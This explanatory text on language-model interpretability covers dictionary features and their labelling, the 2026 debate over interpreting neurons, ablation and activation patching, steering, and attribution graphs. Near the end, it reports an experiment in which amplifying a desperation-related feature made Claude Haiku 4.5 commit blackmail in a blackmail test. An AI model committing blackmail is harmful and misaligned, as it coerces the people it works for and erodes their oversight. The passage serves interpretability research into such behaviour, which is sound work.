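$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

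ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Together, the columns form a *dictionary*, which usually has many more features than $x$ has entries. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total activation of the features, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and this sparsity. The columns all have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the feature activations and lengthening the columns to compensate.

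Suppose that an activation has just two entries, (5, 4), and that the dictionary has three features and no biases.

| Feature | Encoder weights | Weighted sum | After ReLU | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US city | (1, −0.75) | 5 − 3 = 2 | 2 | (1, 0) |
| New York | (0, 1.25) | 5 | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Cooking | (−1, 0) | −5 | 0 | (−1, 0) |

Two features are active, and the decoder adds up their directions:

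$$2\,(1,0)+5\,(0.6,0.8)=(5,4)$$

The reconstruction is perfect here, and the penalty is $7\lambda$, but real dictionaries leave an error. The cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues use predict the output of the feed-forward blocks instead of reconstructing an activation, but people label the resulting features the same way.

### How a unit gets its label

After training, a feature has only a number, so researchers have to label it. They look at the texts that activate it most, a sample of texts that activate it less, and the tokens whose logits its direction raises. Features in early layers often respond to one word, and features in late layers often promote one word, so both kinds are fairly easy to label. Features in the middle layers are harder. A language model can also write the labels. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from model-written labels but generally found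 human ones more reliable.

Arithmetic is a rare case where one can check a label completely. Researchers ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. They had labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5" based on what followed the tokens where it fired in ordinary text. The plots showed that it fired when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. For 17 + 28, which equals 45, the feature should fire under the first label but not the second.

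The wrong label would have hidden a step of the computation. A feature that is active for every sum of 5 can't be computed from the two numbers in one step. Before the threshold, a feature's value is a contribution from the first number plus one from the second, plus a constant. The values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4:

$$v(1,4)+v(2,3)=v(1,3)+v(2,4)$$

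If both values on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also fire for a sum of 4 or 6. The model needs intermediate features for particular pairs of digits, such as the "6 + 9" feature. Ameisen and colleagues made many labelling mistakes even in arithmetic, and they expect worse with features for different degrees of refusal, where no complete set of inputs exists.

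A label can also miss what a unit adds to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" in two prompts on unrelated topics, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

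Labels are less reliable for weak activations, because those are often polysemantic even when the strong ones are not. A feature may also fire for a reason other than its main one. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model names basketball as Michael Jordan's sport, and one feature they included responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan".

### Features that are narrower than their labels

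Ameisen and colleagues often label a feature "say X", meaning that it promotes the token X. To test such a label, they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve. They found only features that fired on some of the prompts, so "say 'during'" was too broad a label for any of them. Perhaps each one represents "during" in a particular kind of context.

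This is *feature splitting*: the dictionary divides what people think of as one concept into several narrower ones. It appeared to get worse with larger dictionaries. Smaller dictionaries would have more general features but capture less of the computation. The researchers group related features by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information. Splitting also complicates comparisons between outputs, since two answers containing the same word may have no "say" feature in common.

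The penalty in the loss can also cause *feature absorption*, a related problem in which a specific feature takes over cases from a general one. In the example above, the activation (5, 4) incurred a penalty of $7\lambda$ as a combination of "US city" and "New York". Its length is about 6.4, so a new feature for New York City, pointing exactly along it, would reconstruct it with a penalty of about $6.4\lambda$. If that activation is common, training can lower the loss by adding the new feature and keeping the other two silent. The "US city" feature then stops firing on the largest US city, and an investigator who found it inactive might wrongly conclude that the model had not represented a city. Ameisen and colleagues mention a "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles" feature as the typical result.

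### The return to neurons in 2026

Because of these problems, some researchers have gone back to neurons, which require no second network. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons whose weak activations were set to zero, and found that transcoders were substantially more interpretable and substantially better at reproducing the model's computation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that neurons were as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and used them to trace circuits. The two results are compatible because the first compares neurons with transcoders and the second compares them with SAEs.

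The wider dispute began in October 2026 with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, including evidence he helped produce. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He also retrained the model with an improved architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. When he made the network smaller, its neurons became more general (one neuron for many kinds of car) and didn't take on unrelated concepts.

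This is good evidence that architecture caused much of the polysemanticity in one image model. The evidence for language models is more tentative. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, so each neuron counts twice. For comparison, he cites a 2023 result in which the median neuron of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric, and an OpenAI project from the same year that found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

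Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single function. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this spread to related inputs "recursive generalization" and does not count it as an arbitrary mixture. The training history explains why the neuron responds to both, but an inventive person could find a connection between almost any two inputs, so a better test of a description is whether it predicts how the neuron behaves on new text.

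In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. Texts written from the descriptions could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

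The 95% is only modest evidence for the descriptions because random text is an easy comparison. The description "Colorado" would pass even if the neuron responded only to some mentions of Colorado. The simulation is a harder test because it requires predicting the activation strength at each token. It covers only strong activations, but Tigges and colleagues argue that these account for most of the neurons' effect on the model's output. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero at every step, the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) rose by only 2.9%.

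They also redefined what it means for a neuron to have one function. They traced which earlier units drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped its firings into "modes" by these connections. This method would correctly count a neuron's responses to two different-looking inputs as one function if the model uses them in the same way. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, though they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

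In November, Shone and Dunlap, who worked at Anthropic, used the Jacobian lens to put each neuron's output vector into words. They tested these descriptions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

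The 1% figure measures something narrower than Cammarata's 90%. A neuron could fire on ten unrelated topics and still pass, provided that it didn't add two unrelated concepts at the same time. That property may be more useful for explaining one output, because the investigator wants to know what the neuron contributed on this text. However, the measurement depends on the lens, which scores single tokens and returns mostly noise in early layers. Shone and Dunlap's second article provides some practical support. Neurons chosen for both what activates them and what they add detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

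### Objections

The broadest criticism is that being able to read neurons is far from understanding the model. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's internals.

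The most detailed criticism concerns scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models (those without experts), by a factor of 1.4 to 6. An explanation of one token that covered all these neurons would therefore get longer as models grew, even if every neuron had a perfect label. An explanation of one logit difference may need far fewer neurons, because the loss depends on everything the model does to predict a text.

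Goodfire's choice of a mixture-of-experts model may also have helped its result. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that neurons inside experts are markedly less polysemantic than those in dense models. The router, which assigns tokens to experts, sends each expert only a limited range of them. When inneratom-ai sorted the tokens in two such models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The test did not include Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives. Goodfire also left out the "shared expert", which runs on every token. With it included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons, not 7.8%. Cammarata says that dense and mixture-of-experts models gave roughly similar results, and his own percentages come from a dense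 model. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure directly.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used. Descriptions that work on ordinary documents might fail on gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. People often want an explanation precisely because an output was unusual, so this objection matters for investigating incidents. An average over ordinary text, such as the 2.9% rise in loss, could also hide weak activations that are important in rare cases.

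A label for a neuron or learned feature that was tested at one activation strength may not hold at another. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours when he added it to a model's activations at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each produced one behaviour separately but an unrelated one when added together. If the vectors that neurons write behaved the same way, an activation of 2 might mean something different from an activation of 8 in the same neuron. Hewitt searched for these vectors, and a model may not use any like them, but he argues that nobody has a defensible definition of a "natural" direction that would rule them out. His experiments don't show that ordinary labels are wrong.

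Researchers still disagree about superposition. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), an Anthropic paper from August, still describes neurons as polysemantic. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests a compromise in which concepts are crowded together in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that the stream needs compression far more than the neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. If she is right, neurons could be readable even though the stream they read from and write to is not. Their connections could still mislead, because, as Turner and colleagues point out, units sharing a narrow stream can have strong connections in the weights even if they are never active together.

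### What one can conclude from a firing

If a feature labelled "US city" fires just before a wrong answer, the encoder's weighted sum for that feature exceeded its threshold on that text. If the label has predicted the feature's behaviour on new texts, the firing is evidence that the input mentioned a US city or something the dictionary treats the same way. A different dictionary might divide the same activation differently, as the New York City feature did with (5, 4). A neuron is part of the model and doesn't depend on a dictionary, but the investigator still chooses its label and threshold.

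The firing doesn't show that the model would have answered differently without it. Later layers may not use what a unit represents. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a Spanish passage, for example, "Spanish" was readable from its activations, but later layers didn't use it. To find out whether the "US city" feature contributed to the wrong answer, an investigator has to change its activation and run the rest of the model again.

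## How is a component shown to have caused the output?

Suppose a model continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and an investigator using a lens finds "Rome" in the output of a feed-forward block halfway through the model. To test whether this block mattered, the investigator runs the model on the prompt again with the same weights, replaces the block's output with other numbers, and lets the later layers compute from the altered stream. If the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" falls from 4 to 1, the original activation had an effect of 3 relative to the replacement. The measured effect always depends on the replacement, so the investigator has to choose it carefully.

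### Removing an activation

*Ablation* removes or overwrites a component's activation to see what changes. The component can be an attention head, a whole block, a neuron or a feature. The simplest replacement is zero, but later layers may rely on something the component writes for every text. Zero ablation deletes that as well, so the answer may change for reasons unrelated to the Colosseum.

Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of texts, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's activation on one other text. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that both methods remove only the information that varies across the chosen texts. If the next word in every text is the name of a city, they remove the information about which city it is but keep the information that it is a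 city.

Miller and colleagues illustrate the difference with a tiny model compiled from a known program, which computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation of this connection breaks the program, while resample ablation changes nothing. The connection therefore belongs to the mechanism only if working out positions is part of the task.

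Mean ablation can also produce a value that never occurs. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) repeats an example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle, and whose mean is the circle's centre. Resampling instead uses an activation that did occur on some text, but the result depends on which text is chosen, so researchers usually average over several.

### Copying an activation from another run

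*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another. The two runs need prompts that differ in one respect, and Heimersheim and Nanda show that the choice of difference affects which components the method finds. Pairing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while pairing the first prompt with an Italian translation finds components that deal with the language. Patching a component that does the same thing on both prompts has no effect, even if the component is important.

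The experiment takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the investigator runs the original prompt and saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the investigator runs the altered prompt and records the output.
3. In the patched run, the investigator runs the altered prompt again, but overwrites one activation with its saved value from the clean run.

If LD is the logit difference, the share that the patch recovers is

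$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

With a clean value of 4, a corrupted value of 0 and a patched value of 3, the share is 3/4, or 75%. If the corrupted prompt had favoured "Paris" by 4, the same patched value would give a share of 7/8, or about 88%. Investigators repeat the third run for every component of interest. The shares need not add up to 100%, since a late component can carry the effect of several earlier ones.

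Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. If the investigator starts from random words and restores only the neuron's activation, the model predicts "Prize" again. Restoring only the head's output doesn't recover the answer, because "Peace" is still missing. Copying activations from a clean run into a corrupted one is called *denoising*, and it tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the answer.

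The reverse procedure, *noising*, copies corrupted activations into the clean run and tests whether an activation is necessary. Noising would find both the head and the neuron here. But if either of two components could produce the answer on its own, noising would find neither and denoising would find both, so it is best to run the experiment in both directions.

The logit difference is a better score here than a probability, because the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. The logit difference can still be misleading when a patch damages the model. The corrupted run gives "Paris" a high score, so damage tends to lower that score and make "Rome" look better by comparison. Looking at the two logits separately shows whether "Rome" rose or "Paris" fell.

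### Single connections and quick estimates

Patching a component changes the input of everything after it. *Path patching* sends the changed activation to one chosen component and the original to all the others. This can show whether head A affects the output only through head B, or directly while B amplifies or cancels its signal. Ordinary patching can't distinguish these cases. Patching only the direct path from A to the output changes the output only in the second case.

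Testing every neuron separately takes one run per neuron, which is impractical when there are two million of them at each token. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from a clean run, a corrupted run and one backward pass, a calculation that gives the sensitivity of the logit difference to every activation. For an activation $a$,

$$\Delta\text{LD}\approx (a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot\left.\frac{\partial\,\text{LD}}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

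If the activation differs by 2 between the runs and the sensitivity is 0.5, the estimated effect is 1.

The formula assumes that the sensitivity stays the same over the whole change. Suppose the activation feeds a later ReLU neuron, which adds its output to the logit difference. The neuron's weighted sum is −1 in the corrupted run, and the patch would raise it to 2, so the neuron's output would rise from 0 to 2 and the true effect is 2. But ReLU is flat at −1, so the sensitivity and the estimate are both zero.

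*Integrated gradients* correct this by averaging the sensitivity along a straight line between the two activations. In the example, the sensitivity is 0 for the first third of the line and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3. Multiplying that by the difference of 3 between the activations gives the right answer, 2. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page that describes the method for input words, puts the number of passes through the model at roughly 50 to 300. The usual compromise is to shortlist components with the faster estimate and then patch each one. Patching catches false alarms on the shortlist, but not components that the estimate wrongly scored as zero.

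### Tracing a fact in GPT-2 XL

The best-known use of patching is *causal tracing*. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts. For example, given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should answer "Seattle". The researchers corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, here "The Space Needle". Then they restored the clean residual stream at one layer and position at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back.

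Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. States just before the answer also had a strong effect, as expected, but the effect at the subject's name was new. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that name token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

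Meng and colleagues then tested whether the feed-forward blocks transmitted the effect. They restored the stream in a low layer while holding the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values, and the restoration lost its effect. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead did not cause a similar loss. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

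The result depended heavily on the noise. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the feed-forward experiment on 145 pairs of prompts and corrupted each prompt by swapping in another real subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped names, and with swapped names there was no clear peak around layer 16. Restoring several neighbouring blocks at once, as Meng and colleagues had done, also gave a sharper peak than adding up the effects of single blocks.

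Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal computation. Their evidence comes from a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found that one attention head helps with this task, but it appeared to hurt when the input was corrupted with noise, though not when names were swapped. They don't dismiss the original results, and in some arithmetic tasks swapped inputs gave the sharper peak. Still, the apparent concentration of factual recall in a few layers depended a good deal on the method. Whether causal tracing shows where to edit a fact is a separate question.

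### Causes that a single ablation misses

An effect is *overdetermined* when it has several causes that are each sufficient. Mueller explains this with an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it. The bottle still breaks if either rock is removed, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Similarly, suppose that two neurons each raise a logit difference by 3 when active alone, but by only 3.2 together because a later unit is near its ceiling. Ablating either neuron alone lowers the logit difference by 0.2, while ablating both lowers it by 3.2.

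Researchers can detect overdetermination, where two components are each enough to cause the output, by ablating both together and by injecting each one's activation into a run where both are absent. Testing every combination is impractical, since 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs alone, so researchers search greedily, adding one component at a time. In 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components' effects in these models usually add up, so ablating a single cause usually reveals at least part of its effect.

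There is better evidence for *compensation*, in which a later component does more after an earlier one is removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the outputs of individual layers in a 7-billion-parameter model and measured how much every other layer then contributed to the top token's logit. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. Late feed-forward blocks, which often lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablation could therefore make a layer that contributed 1.0 appear to contribute only 0.3.

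*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that models from several families, run on ordinary text, compensate when an individual attention head is ablated. The paper measures compensation by subtracting the change in the head's direct contribution from the change in the logit. If a head contributed 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the compensation is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

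Part of this compensation comes from the normalisation before the unembedding, which amplifies the remaining contributions when removing a head shrinks the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda demonstrated this with a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only the normalisation could respond. Setting the head's output to zero sometimes raised the correct logit, even though the head had been contributing to it. They estimate that the normalisation accounts for up to about 30% of compensation, but regard the figure as rough.

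An investigator can reduce the problem of other components compensating for an ablated one by avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation fixed, or patching only the direct path to the output. Ablating the backup components too reveals the effect they masked. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the original layer or the compensating one should count as responsible. For an output that already exists, the original layer seems responsible. Similarly, if Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, hers breaks it, even though Billy's would have done so a moment later. The small effect of removing a layer shows that the model would probably have produced the same token anyway.

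A component can also shape an intermediate step without measurably changing the output. Earlier researchers traced how the small model Pythia-70M continues a numbered list. They found a feature for "the next item in a sequence" but no features feeding into it. Mueller instead measured effects on that feature's activation rather than on the final logits. This revealed features for particular numbers, which fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for rising sequences.

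### Effects that the patch itself creates

An intervention can also suggest a cause that wasn't there. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested three common types of intervention in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, and all three produced activations outside the model's natural range. For example, suppose that two entries of an activation always lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero, and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur. Combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

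This is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference, but it can also switch on a part of the network that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues constructed a small network that answers "A" when any of three ReLU units is active. The third unit computes

$$\text{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$$

On natural inputs of class A, such as (1, 0, 1, 0), the third unit's output is zero, and one of the other two units gives the answer. The natural class B input (0, 0, 1, 0) activates none of the three units. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to this B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The answer flips to "A", but the only active unit is the third, with a value of 0.5, and it never fires on natural inputs. The experiment appears to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't use.

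To guard against this, researchers can move the patched activation back into the range of natural class A activations and repeat the test. In the example, the flip then disappears. They can also check whether the patch activated any units that are silent on natural inputs, and try the patch in other contexts, because a patch that seems harmless on one prompt may change the answer on another. Grant and colleagues also penalised unnatural activations while training an intervention on a 7-billion-parameter model, which brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without losing accuracy. They caution that activations closer to natural ones are not always safe. Some software now includes warnings. In *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score answers during training, zero ablation is treated as unnatural by construction, and users are advised to read its results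 alongside a check for divergence.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a related illusion that arises when researchers patch only one direction of an activation. Consider an activation with two entries. The first is 1 on prompts about Rome and −1 on prompts about Paris, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use the second entry, and a positive value would favour "Rome", but it is zero on every prompt. The activation is therefore (1, 0) for Rome and (−1, 0) for Paris, and does not affect the answer.

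Now the investigator patches the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the Rome run into the Paris run. The two runs differ along this direction because their first entries differ. Matching them along it means adding (1, 1) to the Paris activation, which becomes (0, 1). The second entry is positive for the first time, and the model answers "Rome". The patch has turned a difference in the first entry, which the model ignores, into a change in the second, which had been dormant.

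Patching the whole activation reveals the illusion, because it gives (1, 0) and leaves the answer unchanged. Another way to reveal it is to split the direction into the part that later layers use and the part they don't use, then patch only the part they use. The risk is greatest when an algorithm searches for the direction that changes the output most, since a direction that includes a dormant part can score well.

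### Scores that depend on the method

Researchers often test a whole circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the logit difference remains. Miller and colleagues repeated this test on the circuit that GPT-2 small was thought to use for sentences like the one about John and Mary. The original researchers had reported 87%, but other reasonable methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating connections gave higher scores than ablating whole components. The seven earlier studies they compared had each used a different combination of such choices.

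Even the order of averaging mattered. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit alone gives 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. On the real task, the percentages for individual prompts also varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands, so a circuit with a good average can still fail on many sentences.

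Miller and colleagues recommend stating the ablation procedure exactly and matching it to the claim. If an explanation names particular connections and token positions, the test should ablate those. Zero ablation suits an explanation of how the model predicts that a name comes next, while mean ablation suits an explanation of which name it predicts. They also advise reporting the worst cases. For a trace of one output, this means testing the circuit on that prompt instead of relying on its average score.

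### Which features change the output when steered

*Steering* sets an activation to a value that the investigator chooses, usually by adding a multiple of a direction to the stream or by multiplying a feature's activation. The change often has to be large. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiplied features by up to 15, which increases the risk of unnatural activations. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why smaller changes often aren't enough. In five of seven families of open models, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had just written, and the reversal grew roughly in proportion to the previous layer's output, so the next layer could undo part of a small change.

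Many features that are active on a prompt have no effect on the answer when steered. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results from May, gives the example of a model asked for the colour of grass in one word. Two active features both seemed to mean "green", because they fired on similar texts and promoted similar words. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

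The researchers found the difference by looking at each feature's connections to features in later layers, ranked by weight after adjusting for how often the connected features are active together. The effective feature fed others involved in naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The ineffective one mostly fed features for the codes that represent colours in software, which suggested that it should matter when a prompt asks for such a code. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed this feature, the model gave the code for blue.

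To see whether this generalised, they assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group had a steering effect on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be the effective one. It scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most, where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. The score improved to 0.446 when it also saw the words each feature promotes, to 0.381 when it saw the downstream connections instead of those words, and to 0.355 when it saw all three. Connections are therefore a useful clue, but they are far too weak to replace the steering experiment, and ten groups is a small sample.

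The same researchers applied the method to features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a blackmail test like the one Opus 4.6 faced. Only one candidate had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others seemed to concern talking about it. Strengthening that feature, but not the others, made the model commit blackmail. Because Haiku 4.5 normally refuses in this test, the result shows what the feature can do at an artificially high strength. To show that the feature had caused a particular act of blackmail, an investigator would need to suppress it in a run where the model chose blackmail without steering.

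## How is the path from prompt to output traced?

Ablation and steering test components that an investigator has already picked out. But hundreds of features may be active at a single token, and testing them one by one doesn't show how one feature activated another. An *attribution graph* is a diagram that shows which features raised or lowered other features and the final token on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues published the method on March 27, 2025. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published the same day.

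One feature's contribution to another is easy to calculate when every step between them only multiplies by a fixed weight and then adds. A transformer's feed-forward blocks, attention weights and normalisation break this pattern. Ameisen and colleagues replace the feed-forward blocks with features, and hold the attention weights and normalisation at the values they had on the prompt.

### A substitute for the feed-forward blocks

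A *transcoder* reads what goes into a feed-forward block and predicts what comes out, so its features can take over the block's job in the computation. In a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the output of the feed-forward block at that layer and at every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations are

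$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right)$$

JumpReLU turns every value below a threshold into zero and leaves larger values unchanged. The prediction for the block's real output $y^{\ell}$ adds up the contributions of features from that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

A feature at layer 3 of an 18-layer model would have 16 output vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 18. Training minimises

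$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{\ell}\lVert\hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i\tanh\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

As in a sparse autoencoder, the first term penalises errors and the second penalises active features. The researchers choose $\lambda$ and $c$. Because tanh levels off at 1, strengthening an already strongly active feature barely raises the penalty, so the penalty is close to a count of the active features. Multiplying by the length of a feature's output vectors replaces the sparse autoencoder's rule that every such vector has length 1.

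Ameisen and colleagues trained their largest CLT for Haiku on about 16 billion tokens. It had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) make paths through the graph shorter by letting features write to many layers. The residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer, so a model has to keep strengthening information to stop later additions from drowning it out. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT reduced this path to features in the first layer. In the researchers' comparison, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

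This simplification could also be misleading. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other, but the CLT graph leaves this out. If these features also reinforce each other in the original model, the shorter graph describes a different process from the one the model used.

### Making the copy exact on one prompt

Putting the predictions in place of the real block outputs gives a *replacement model*. It is an imperfect copy, since errors at one layer feed into the next, and the best one for a small research model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. A copy that might have produced a different token is a poor basis for explaining the one that the original produced. For each prompt, the researchers therefore build a *local replacement model*:

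1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights and normalisation factors. The copy uses these values instead of calculating its own.
2. At every layer and position, they subtract the CLT's prediction from the block's real output and add the difference back as a constant.

All activations and logits now match the original exactly. Adding back the errors would produce this match even with a badly trained CLT, so the match is not evidence that the CLT is good. The errors are constants and appear in the graph as error nodes, which feed other nodes but have no inputs. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can show what a head moved between positions but not why the head attended there.

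The only non-linear steps left between the prompt and the logits are the features' thresholds.

### Calculating the edges

The graph has a node for each token embedding, each active feature at each position, each error and each of the likeliest next tokens. The edge from a feature $s$ to a later node $t$ is the source's activation times a *virtual weight*:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad w_{s\to t}=\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}(d_s^{\ell})^{\top}J_{\ell}\,e_t$$

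Here $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector that $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the list of weights $t$ uses to read the stream. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ accounts for everything that happens to the written vector between $s$ and $t$, including attention heads moving it to other positions. The weight is "virtual" because the model doesn't store it as a connection, and it is computed by multiplying out all the direct routes between the two nodes.

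A feature's incoming edges add up to its value before the threshold. One backward pass from a node gives all of its incoming edges, so the computation needed to build a graph grows with the number of active features.

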